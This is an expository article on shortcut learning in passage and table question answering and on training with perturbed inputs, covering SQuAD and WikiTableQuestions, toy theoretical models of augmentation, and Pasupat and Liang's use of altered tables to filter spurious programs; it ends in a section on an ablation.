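# Training on Perturbed Passages and Tables as a Defence against Shortcut Learning in Question Answering

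## Shortcuts in question answering and the idea of training on altered inputs

Question answering is a task in natural language processing in which a program receives a question and source material and must return the answer. Most such programs are neural networks that learn from thousands of examples, each containing a question, a source and the correct answer. A network can learn to give correct answers without learning the task the questions require, by relying on an incidental pattern in the examples that points to the answer. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. One defence is to alter some of the training examples so that the pattern no longer leads to the answer, then train the network on both the original and altered examples.

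### Answering from a passage and from a table

For passages, the standard dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). It holds 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read each paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers, so every answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place. Scores on SQuAD are usually F1 scores, which give partial credit when a predicted answer shares some of its words with the correct one.

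For tables, many studies use WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), which Pasupat and Liang (2015) introduced in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*. They picked Wikipedia tables with at least eight rows and five columns and paid workers to write questions about them, often with a prompt that called for a calculation or a word such as "first". Other workers then answered the questions, and Pasupat and Liang kept only answers on which at least two workers agreed. The result is 22,033 questions over 2,108 tables. No table in the test set also appears in training. One of their examples, shortened, is a table of the Summer Olympics:

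| Year | Country | Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Greece | 14 |
| 1900 | France | 24 |
| 1904 | USA | 12 |
| … | … | … |
| 2004 | Greece | 201 |
| 2008 | China | 204 |
| 2012 | UK | 204 |

The answer to the question "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" is 2004. The intended method is to find the table rows for Greece, take the latest and read off the year.

### What a shortcut is

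Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify the shapes by position. It does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move.

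Ordinary testing cannot catch shortcut learning because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so a pattern that helps on one also helps on the other. The shortcut can be detected only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

In reading comprehension, the best-known shortcut is word overlap between the question and a sentence in the passage. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives an example from a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, BiDAF, a strong model of the time, correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence that shared vocabulary with the question: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Four consecutive words from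 the question appeared in the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where BiDAF withstood an added sentence, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it failed. This fits a model that picks the sentence whose wording best matches the question, and is right only when the true sentence matches better than the added one. SQuAD's makers had tried to prevent such overlap by asking workers to use their own words and disabling copying and pasting from the paragraph.

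Tables offer a different shortcut, the position of the answer. In preliminary work for *ROBUT*, a benchmark of altered table questions, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) noticed that answers in WTQ often come from the first three or last two rows. They attribute this to the workers who wrote the questions, who tend to ask about the rows they see first or last. A model can therefore gain accuracy by favouring those rows regardless of the question. Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) illustrate such a preference in *TABLEFORMER*. They gave TAPAS, a widely used table model, a list of songs and asked for the longest song length. It returned 5:00, from the bottom of the table, when the correct answer was 5:02. When they moved the row with 5:02 to the bottom, TAPAS returned 5:02, which on its own would have suggested that the model had compared the lengths.

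The wording of a question can also serve as a shortcut. Questions in WTQ that require counting usually begin with "how many", and Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on the dataset rely on the phrase and are likely to answer incorrectly when it is replaced with "what is the quantity of". "How many" also appears in questions that don't require counting. One of Pasupat and Liang's questions about the Olympics table, "How many more participants were there in 1900 than in the first year?", requires subtracting 14 from 24, so a model that treats "how many" as a cue to count rows cannot work out the answer, 10.

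*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes another shortcut, in which models answer from the first few words of a question, for instance by looking for an entity of the right type. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) measured how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer and found that models often ignored important words. They then used these measurements to rewrite questions, which reduced one table model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%.

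Newer and much larger models are still sensitive to layout. On *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of table tasks, four leading models of the time scored lower after row shuffling and lower still after column shuffling. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) damaged WTQ tables in ways a person could repair, such as shifting a column down so that it no longer lined up with the others. When given the table as text and allowed to run code, GPT-5.4 fell from 84.0% to 65.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 87.6% to 78.9%. These losses are weaker evidence of shortcuts than the earlier cases, because the model must repair the table as well as answer the question.

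### Adding altered copies to the training set

The defence is a form of data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with modified copies of its own examples. Applied to the Olympics table it goes like this:

1. Take a training example: the table, the question about Greece and the answer 2004.
2. Alter it. Here, put the rows in a random order.
3. Keep the answer if it still holds, or work out the new one. The year is still 2004, although the cell that holds it has moved.
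4. Add the altered copy to the training set.
5. Train the model again on the enlarged set.

Yang and colleagues trained TAPAS on tables whose rows and columns they had shuffled, keeping each header with its column. Because TAPAS answers by selecting cells, they also updated the recorded positions of the correct cells. They made 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 shuffled versions of each table and used one version per pass through the training data.

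In the original tables, the answer is often in the bottom rows. In the shuffled copies, it is equally likely to be in any row, so favouring the bottom rows doesn't help, while finding Greece and comparing years works in every copy. Because the originals stay in the training set, augmentation makes the shortcut less reliable but doesn't remove it from the data.

### Kinds of alteration

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a passage, table or question. It is answer-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, as with shuffled rows or an irrelevant extra sentence. It is answer-changing, or counterfactual, if a small edit makes a different answer correct. For example, replacing "last" with "first" in the question about Greece changes the answer to 1896. A shuffled table exposes oversensitivity, Jia and Liang's term for a model changing its answer when the correct answer is still the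 same. An edited question exposes what they call overstability, in which the model keeps its old answer even though the correct one has changed. An added decoy sentence also exposes overstability, even though it preserves the correct answer, because the model treats a sentence about another player and another game as though it answered the question.

Whether a change preserves the answer depends on the question. Shuffling rows doesn't affect the answer to most questions, but it changes the answer to "what is the last region listed on the table?", so an augmentation script that keeps the old answer trains the model on a wrong one. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, searched for words such as "first", "last" and "top", checked the matches by hand and found that only 3.0% of WTQ questions depend on row order.

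It is not always clear whether a method is a shortcut. Pasupat and Liang's system turns a question into a logical form, a small program that computes the answer from the table. For the question about Greece, the program they give as correct takes the Greek row with the highest row number. This returns 2004 because the table is sorted by year, but after a shuffle it may return 1896. Whether the program counts as a shortcut depends on the intended solution, which Geirhos and colleagues concede is a matter of judgement. Anyone who trains on shuffled tables has decided that row order should not affect the answer.

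Perturbations can be random, chosen without regard to any model, or adversarial, chosen because they make a particular model fail. Training on the adversarial kind is called adversarial training. Usage varies, however, and Zhao and colleagues list random row shuffles among their adversarial perturbations. Dong and colleagues removed the order-dependent questions from WTQ and compared random reorderings of rows and columns with the most damaging ones that a gradient-based search could find. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, scored 0.47 on the original tables, 0.33 after one random reordering and 0.26 after the worst reordering the search found. The worst of 20 random reorderings gave 0.30, so chance alone can produce much of the additional drop from 0.33 to 0.26. A test with random changes is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. Searching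 also takes a lot of computation, since even an eight-by-eight table has about 1.6 billion orderings.

### How studies measure the effect

Clean accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on the original test data. Perturbed accuracy is the same share on the altered data. Robustness accuracy, as Zhao and colleagues define it, is the share of questions the model got right before the change that it still gets right afterwards.

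Suppose a model answers 100 table questions and gets 60 right. The tester then shuffles the rows and asks the same questions again. The model now gets 45 of those 60 right, along with 5 of the 40 it had missed. Its clean accuracy is 60%, and its perturbed accuracy is 50%. Its robustness accuracy, the share of originally correct answers that are still correct after the shuffle, is 45 out of 60, or 75%.

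The fall from 60% to 50% understates the disturbance, because 20 answers switched between right and wrong and some of the switches cancelled out. Yang and colleagues observed this in practice on SQA, a set of linked questions derived from WTQ. After shuffling, the accuracy of one version of TAPAS fell only 3.7 points, from 61.1% to 57.4%, but 14.0% of its predictions switched. Roughly nine answers in a hundred went from right to wrong, and five went from wrong to right.

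Robustness accuracy means little without clean accuracy, because it covers only the questions a model answered correctly before the input was changed. A model that answers just 10 of 100 questions correctly scores 100% if it still gets those 10 right after the change.

Measures with similar names can be calculated differently. Dutta and colleagues use "robustness" for perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which in the worked example would be 50 over 60, or 83%, not 75%. That ratio can fall while a model improves. When they trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on a mixture of intact and damaged tables, its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9% on intact tables and from 30.4% to 39.1% on damaged ones. The ratio dropped from 93% to 70% because accuracy rose faster on intact tables. *RoTA* (2026), which proposes a way of feeding tables to language models, instead reports consistency, or how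 often the prediction stays the same after a reordering. This measure counts a wrong answer as a success if it doesn't change.

### Three results that are easy to confuse

When a study finds that training on altered examples "improved robustness", it may have shown any of three things.

The narrowest result is resistance to the changes the model trained on, shown by higher accuracy on new questions perturbed in the same way. A wider result is resistance to kinds of change that were absent from training, such as renamed column headers for a model that saw only shuffled rows. A third is better accuracy on an out-of-distribution test, which uses unaltered questions from another source. Ho and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "robust" for a model that holds up under adversarial attack and "able to generalise" for one that does well on data from elsewhere.

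A gain of the narrowest kind does not imply either of the others. A model can handle a familiar perturbation by learning a new shortcut. If every altered training paragraph has its irrelevant sentence at the end, the model only needs to ignore the last sentence, and Jia and Liang suspected that a model they had retrained on such paragraphs had learned to do this. Removing one shortcut also leaves the others in place. Shuffling a table's rows makes position a poor guide to the answer, but every "how many" question keeps its wording, so the model still associates that phrase with counting. Data from a new source may contain unfamiliar vocabulary and require harder calculations, and a model that no longer prefers the bottom rows may still be unable to do the subtraction.

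## Theory and toy problems: when altered examples remove a shortcut and when they cannot

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers. Altered examples affect the network only through that loss. Most of the theory therefore concerns how these examples change the loss, in problems small enough to solve by hand or to train a network on hundreds of times.

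### Average loss and worst-case loss

Take n training examples. Write xᵢ for the question and source in example i, yᵢ for the correct answer, θ for the network's parameters and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss on one example. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. With K altered copies of every example, the quantity to minimise becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/(K+1)) Σₖ ℓ(θ; aₖ(xᵢ), yᵢₖ)

Here Σ is a sum, i runs from 1 to n and k from 0 to K. The k-th alteration is aₖ, and yᵢₖ is the correct answer after it. The alteration a₀ leaves the input unchanged. If an alteration preserves the answer, yᵢₖ equals yᵢ.

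*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) analyses this kind of average for alterations that form a group, such as row shuffles. In a group, every alteration can be reversed by another in the group, and applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single one. The framework assumes that an altered input is about as likely to occur as an original one. Training against shortcuts deliberately breaks that assumption. For example, shuffling WTQ tables spreads out answers that had clustered in the first and last rows.

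The worst-case objective comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In the same notation it is

(1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(θ; a(xᵢ), yᵢ), over all a in A

where A is the set of allowed alterations and max picks the one with the highest loss. Training repeats two steps: search for the alteration that most harms the current network, then adjust θ to lower the loss on it. A network can score well on the average objective while failing badly on a few alterations. It cannot do so on the worst-case objective.

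### One true feature and one shortcut

Suppose a passage has two candidate sentences and the network must choose the one that contains the answer. Let y be +1 if the answer is in the first sentence and −1 if it is in the second, each half the time. The true feature, t, indicates which sentence is about the thing in the question, and it always equals y. The shortcut, s, indicates which sentence shares more words with the question. In the original data, s equals y for 90% of questions. For two-valued quantities like these, the correlation is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so the correlation between s and y starts at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

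An augmentation script could add question words to one of the two sentences at random, so that s agrees with y in half of the copies, or it could always add them to the wrong sentence, as in Jia and Liang's decoys, so that s never agrees with y. If q is the share of altered copies in the training set, the correlation between s and y is 0.8 − 0.8q with random additions and 0.8 − 1.8q with additions only to the wrong sentence.

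| Share of altered copies | Correlation, words added at random | Correlation, words always added to the wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 44% | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 75% | 0.20 | −0.55 |

A network that could read t without error would need nothing else. Suppose that at some stage of training it reads s perfectly but reads t correctly only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to s. When the two disagree, it does best to follow the more reliable one. On the original data that is the shortcut, which is right 90% of the time. The shortcut's accuracy falls below 80% once random additions exceed 25% of the training set, or once decoys exceed 11%. But when decoys exceed 78%, the sentence with more shared words is wrong more than 80% of the time, and the network does best to pick the sentence with fewer shared words, which is also a shortcut.

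A similar reversal appears with real questions. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions, varying the share whose answer was not in the first sentence of the passage. When that share was 70%, BERT scored equally well on questions answered in the first sentence and on the others. Above 70%, its scores on first-sentence questions fell.

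For word matching, almost no mixture closed the gap, and Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the proportions is not enough for such shortcuts. But equal scores may be the wrong target, because a sentence that repeats the question's words helps any reader. These questions could stay easier even for a model that doesn't depend on the overlap.

### Why shortcut questions dominate training

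The 80% in the worked example stands for a network that has not yet mastered the true feature. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, studied how networks reach that stage. They made paired easy and hard versions of SQuAD questions, and paraphrased text by translating it from English to German to Chinese and back to English. In one of their two datasets, the hard version of a "who", "when" or "where" question has a passage with several candidate answers of the right type. The easy version leaves out the sentences containing the rival candidates, so a network can answer a "when" question by picking the only date.

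BiDAF's F1 score on hard test questions was 69% after training on hard questions alone and 55% when 90% of the training questions were easy. BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its own training set after 250 steps with easy questions and 350 with hard ones. BERT also needed less capacity for easy questions. When Lai and colleagues masked units in its last layer, 96 remaining units were enough to reach 91% on easy questions, compared with 384 on hard ones.

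When the training set mixed easy and hard questions, scores on the easy ones rose first. When 90% of the questions were easy, the gap between easy and hard scores then stayed wide. Lai and colleagues suggest that once a shortcut works for most training questions, the remaining few contribute too little to the average loss to push the network towards a harder method. If so, a handful of altered copies among thousands of originals would have little effect.

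Another possible cause of the drop from 69% to 55% is that the network had fewer hard questions to learn from. The training set was fixed at 6,306 questions, so when 90% were easy, only about 630 were hard.

### Worst-case training can strengthen a shortcut

Whether searching for the most harmful change is a stronger defence than random alteration depends on what the search may change. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. An attacker may shift all the features, true and spurious, by a total of at most ε. They show that the worst shift turns a squared error of e² into (|e| + ε‖θ‖)², where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights.

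If a true feature and a shortcut carry nearly the same information, a model with weight ½ on each predicts almost as well as a model with weight 1 on the true feature and 0 on the shortcut. The first model's weights have length √(¼ + ¼) = 0.71 and the second's have length 1, so the same attack adds 29% less to the first model's error. Worst-case training therefore moves weight onto the shortcut. This holds when ε limits the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the shift. If ε limits each feature separately, the relevant size is the sum of the weights, which is 1 for both models, and the advantage disappears unless the shortcut feature has a larger scale. Moayeri and colleagues found in tests on five image datasets that adversarially trained classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did.

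Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that perturbed training data can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. They examined a two-feature classifier with a separate limit on each feature. Reliance fell when the shortcut's correlation with the label was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, reliance fell only if the true feature was easier than the shortcut to separate into two classes. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

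In both analyses the attacker can blur the true feature, whereas adding a decoy sentence leaves the sentence with the answer intact. If A contains only changes to the shortcut, worst-case training also avoids the mirror-image problem, because once the network starts to pick the sentence with fewer shared words, the search adds shared words to the correct sentence. The search must be rerun as the network changes, so a fixed set of decoys does not give this protection.

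### Editing one true feature hides the others

An answer-changing edit, by contrast, changes a true feature and the label but leaves the shortcut alone, so the shortcut appears once with each label across the original and edited examples. Joshi and He (2021) analysed this with a linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their model, each feature is the label (+1 or −1) times a fixed number, plus random noise. An edit moves the chosen features to their typical values for the opposite label.

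The table below follows their set-up with two true features, A and B, and one shortcut. It leaves out the noise and sets every typical value to 1. The editor changes only A.

| Example | Label | A | B | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Original 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edited copy of 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited copy of 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average of feature × label | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

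Least-squares regression chooses the weights w that minimise the average squared error. These weights satisfy Mw = c, where c is the last row of the table and M holds the average product of every pair of features. The products A × B and A × shortcut both average 0 over the four examples, so the weight on A can be solved for separately. The remaining equations involve only the weights on B and the shortcut, and their right-hand sides are 0. With noise in the features, the only solution is for both weights to be 0. The regression therefore gives no weight to the shortcut, as intended, but it also gives none to B, because a true feature that was not edited can't be distinguished from a shortcut in this data.

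With noise of variance 1 in every feature, the model gives these weights and accuracies:

| Training data | Weights on A, B, shortcut | Accuracy if the shortcut still follows the label | Accuracy if it is unrelated | Accuracy if it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Copies with A edited | 0.50, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Copies with A and B edited | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

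Editing both true features, A and B, slightly lowers accuracy on familiar data and raises it on both kinds of shifted data. Editing A alone helps only when the shortcut is reversed. When the shortcut merely stops being informative, training without edits does better than editing A alone, because using B raises accuracy more than the shortcut lowers it.

Joshi and He state a general condition for this. Let m be the edited features' share of the total strength of the true features, where strength is the sum of the squared typical values. When the true features and the shortcut are equally strong, they find that incomplete editing is worse than none if m is below 0.767. Their proof treats the edited and unedited true features as uncorrelated, although both follow the label. If that correlation is included, the error is (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) after incomplete editing and 1/6 without edits, so incomplete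 editing is worse only if m is below 0.5.

These calculations mix originals and edited copies equally. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) analyses edited examples alone. Suppose a word appears with the label "yes" 70% of the time. If editors keep the word but always flip the label, the word appears with "yes" 30% of the time in the edited examples, which is just as informative. If they flip the label half the time, the figure is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 50%. Gardner and colleagues prove a version of this rule under independence assumptions that they call unrealistic for human edits, but it fits the two datasets they checked. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, editors flipped the label 43% of the time for the typical word, and almost no words in the edited questions were still detectably associated with an answer. In a set of film reviews where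 editors always flipped the label, the edited texts had as many words associated with a label as the originals.

### Testing the linear model on real edits

To test whether models learn unedited features less well in practice, Joshi and He took edits that crowdworkers had written for BoolQ and sorted them by kind. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, on one kind at a time and tested it on every kind. Each BoolQ training set had 9,427 questions, including 683 edited ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and bold marks the kinds of edit seen in training.

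| Edits in training | Test: single words | Test: negation | Test: phrases | Test: number words | Test: insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Single words | **77.4** | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| Negation | 63.2 | **72.9** | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Phrases | 72.3 | 64.9 | **75.6** | 70.0 | 64.9 |

Accuracy rose by 6.6 to 11.6 points on the kinds of edit seen in training. On unseen kinds, it rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, though some rises were within the variation between training runs. Only training on negation, the narrowest kind of edit, lowered accuracy on other kinds, by 2 to 3 points on single words and phrases. The harm that the linear model predicts was therefore small for question answering and limited to that case. Replacing a word and replacing a phrase are similar operations, so transfer between them is an easy test.

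Losses were larger in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Half of the 1,400 training examples were edited. Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered it on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. The negation test had only 80 examples, and the loss disappeared when Joshi and He used 7,000 training examples, a tenth of them edited.

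The edits did little to improve accuracy on out-of-distribution tests. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on a broader inference dataset after training on edited examples and 73.8% after training on the same number of unedited ones. BERT, the weaker model, scored 60.2% with edited examples and 59.7% with unedited ones. In question answering, adding more edited BoolQ questions lowered scores on a different reading dataset. However, accuracy on the broader inference dataset rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while keeping the inference training set the same size.

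The workers' edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Negation words were already more common in contradictions, and the edits increased the imbalance. On a test that adds an irrelevant negation to each example, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on unedited data.

### When augmentation hurts before it helps

The linear model is given the true features, but a network may have to discover them. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) varied how hard this was in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* Their inputs were sequences of ten numbers, each sequence labelled 1 or 0. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The true feature, which determined the label, was one of four rules of increasing difficulty: the sequence contains a 1, begins with a repeated number, has the same first and last number, or has any two matching neighbours.

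In the 200,000 starting examples, the true feature and the shortcut were both present or both absent, so either one predicted the label perfectly. Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 counterexamples of each of two kinds and trained 1,191 small networks on different mixtures. The first kind had the shortcut without the true feature and was labelled 0. In reading comprehension, this corresponds to a passage with a decoy sentence. The second kind had the true feature without the shortcut and was labelled 1. This corresponds to a passage whose answer sentence shares no words with the question, which is much harder to produce by script than a decoy.

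Adding a small number of true-feature-only examples, up to about 2,000 or 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on sequences of that kind, but accuracy stayed flat or fell on sequences with only the shortcut and on sequences with neither feature. The network may have started to output 1 when there is no 2, which is still a rule about the number 2. Accuracy rose on all kinds of sequence together only when more true-feature-only examples were added.

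The results depended heavily on how hard the rule was to learn. When the rule was "contains a 1", networks learned it even with 10,000 ordinary positive examples for every shortcut-only example. When the rule was "any two neighbours match", equal numbers of the two kinds were not enough. The networks stopped using the 2 as a shortcut but generally did not learn the rule, except in some runs with very many true-feature-only examples. With ten or fewer true-feature-only examples, no number of shortcut-only examples improved accuracy on sequences that had only the true feature.

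A study that adds decoys to its training data and then tests on decoys could therefore report a large gain from a network that has dropped the shortcut without learning anything better. For this reason, Jha and colleagues warn against testing only on the targeted failure. They could not tell whether the 1% mark reflects a proportion or an absolute number of examples. They also trained their networks from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model may already represent the feature the task requires.

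### When the editor guesses the context

So far the edits have been correct. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider edits made by a person or program that has to guess how a text came about. In their example, a classifier must judge whether a product review is helpful, and the reviewer's opinion of the product should make no difference. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and write positively about products they like. The rest are sarcastic, writing positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

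An editor sees a helpful, positive review and must write what the same reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion. The reviewer was most likely straightforward and liked the product, so the editor writes a negative version. If the reviewer had been sarcastic, the correct counterpart would have been neutral. The augmented data teach the classifier to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but don't teach it to treat neutral reviews the same way.

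Mouli and colleagues prove the general point with a small calculation. Let an input be x = z + 2u, where z is a shortcut equal to 1 or −1, and u is a hidden background equal to −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The input x = 1 can come from z = 1 and u = 0, or from z = −1 and u = 1, which is twice as likely. Reversing z changes x to −1 in the first case and to 3 in the second. An editor who considers both cases therefore links 1 to both −1 and 3, and doing the same for every input links all four possible values, −3, −1, 1 and 3. If the editor always picks the likelier case instead, 1 is linked only to 3, and −1 only to −3. A model can then treat these two pairs differently and still satisfy every constraint in the augmented data.

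They propose giving editors several plausible contexts, sampled according to their probability. They report no experiments, and the proof concerns what the data require of a model. A network might treat neutral reviews correctly without having seen an edited one.

An editor can also change the wrong part of a text. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) considers a beer review that praises both smell and taste, where the label concerns only smell. If an editor rewrites the sentence about taste and flips the smell label, the new review still praises the smell but is labelled negative. The edited copy then ties the label to taste, which is the link the edit was supposed to break.

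### What the simplified settings leave out

In the worked example and the linear models, each feature is a separate number that an editor can change without affecting the others. Edits to text and tables rarely change only one feature. A decoy sentence also lengthens the passage and adds a candidate answer, and shuffling rows changes which rows are adjacent as well as where the answer is.

The linear models also add clues together, so each true feature is useful by itself. Table questions often need several operations in sequence. In the question about Greece's last Olympics, neither finding the Greek rows nor comparing years is enough alone. Jha and colleagues' matching-neighbours rule comes closest to this, and it was the hardest for their networks to learn.

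The thresholds depend on the set-up. The 11% and 25% in the worked example follow from the assumed 80% reading accuracy, and the 70% that Shinoda and colleagues found applies to one model, one shortcut and 5,000 questions. None of the experiments used a current large language model, which starts with far more relevant knowledge than BiDAF or a small network trained on number sequences.

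## An ablation on WikiTableQuestions: altered tables used to discard wrong programs

Altered tables can improve training without becoming training examples. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) used them to check whether a program that gives the right answer on one table actually answers the question. In an ablation, which removes one component of a system to measure its contribution, their parser scored 43.3% on WikiTableQuestions when trained only on programs that passed this check and 36.3% without the check. Both scores are low by current standards. *Rethinking Table Pruning in TableQA* (2026) reports 79.4% for a system that trims irrelevant rows and columns before answering.

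### Right answers from wrong programs

Each WTQ example has a question, a table and an answer, but no program. Researchers call this weak supervision because the training data give the answer but not how to compute it. A semantic parser, which translates a question into a logical form and runs it on the table, needs programs to learn from. Researchers usually find these with an automatic search for programs that return the right answer. Many of the results are spurious, meaning they give the right answer for the wrong reason.

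Pasupat and Liang's example is a table of an athlete's results, with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" Without its column of events, the table is:

| Venue | Year | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2001 | 47.12 | 2nd |
| Finland | 2003 | 46.69 | 1st |
| Germany | 2005 | 46.62 | 11th |
| Thailand | 2007 | 182.05 | 1st |
| China | 2008 | 180.32 | 7th |

The answer is Thailand. A correct program, "last win", takes the rows with position 1st, picks the lowest one in the table and returns its venue. A spurious program, "longest time", returns the venue of the row with the largest time. Another, "year before", subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and returns the venue for 2007. All three give Thailand, but changing a single cell can separate them:

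| Program | Original table | China's time becomes 190.32 | China's position becomes 1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last win | Thailand | Thailand | China |
| Longest time | Thailand | China | Thailand |
| Year before | Thailand | Thailand | Thailand |
| Correct answer | Thailand | Thailand | China |

Changing the time leaves the answer as Thailand, so a script could keep the label, but this change exposes only the longest-time program. Changing the position exposes both spurious programs, but it also changes the answer, so somebody has to work out that it is now China.

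Some spurious programs depend on a coincidence in one table. For example, a question may ask how many nations in an Olympic medal table won more than ten silver medals. The answer is five, and Japan's rank also happens to be 5, so a program that looks up Japan's rank gives the right answer. Other programs rely on a pattern that many tables share. If the question is which country won the most gold medals, a program can explicitly use the row-position shortcut by returning the country in the first row, which is usually right because medal tables tend to list the leader first.

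### How the filter works

Pasupat and Liang's method has six steps:

1. **List the candidates.** A search finds every program up to a fixed size that returns the right answer, about 25,000 per question on average. The search is feasible because it groups partial programs that give the same result, since swapping one for another can't change the final answer.
2. **Alter the table.** For each question, a script makes 30 new tables by redrawing the cells in each column from that column's own values. Sorted columns stay sorted, and anything the question mentions, such as "1st", must still appear.
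3. **Run the candidates.** The script runs every program on all 30 tables and groups the programs whose answers always match. This gives 1,237 groups per question on average.
4. **Choose five tables.** The script picks the set of five on which the groups' answers differ most usefully.
5. **Ask people.** Paid workers answer the original question on each of the five tables.
6. **Discard.** Any program that disagrees with the workers' answers goes.

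The choice in step 4 uses a measure of uncertainty. If N groups are equally likely to be correct, the uncertainty expected to remain after the workers answer is

(1/N) Σ nₜ log₂ nₜ

where nₜ is the number of groups that give a particular set of answers t. With eight groups, the uncertainty starts at 3 bits. A table that splits them four and four leaves 2 bits, and a table that splits them seven and one leaves 2.46. Pasupat and Liang searched all possible sets of five tables for the lowest value. With error-free answers, the chosen tables left a single group for 32.7% of questions, compared with 22.6% for five tables picked at random.

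To evaluate the filter, they wrote correct programs by hand for 252 questions. When these programs supplied the answers on the altered tables, the filter removed 98.3% of spurious programs. Workers' answers were less reliable. On the 177 questions where at least two workers had agreed about the original table, the filter removed every candidate in 11.3% of cases, and in another 9% it removed the correct programs and kept wrong ones. On the remaining questions it removed 92.1% of spurious programs. This figure is often quoted, but it excludes the fifth of questions where the filter did harm. Some of the errors came from altered tables that made no sense, such as one in which a person died before they were born. Tolerating one disagreement in five cut the share of questions that lost every candidate to 3%, but the filter then removed only 78% of spurious programs.

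Keeping sorted columns sorted also lets some shortcuts pass the filter. If a medal table runs from most golds to fewest and the script preserves that order, the country in the first row has the most golds in every altered version, so the program that picks the first row passes the check. The filter is therefore better at catching coincidences in a single table than patterns that hold across many tables.

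### The seven-point ablation

Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner (2017), in *Neural Semantic Parsing with Type Constraints for Semi-Structured Tables*, built a neural parser that writes a program piece by piece. Its grammar prevents type errors, such as putting a number where an operation needs a row. The parser scored 43.3% on WTQ, compared with 37.1% for Pasupat and Liang's 2015 parser, the best earlier single model in their comparison. Krishnamurthy and colleagues credited the grammar and a component that links words in the question to entries in the table. Without the grammar's type constraints, accuracy on development data fell from 42.7% to 31.6%.

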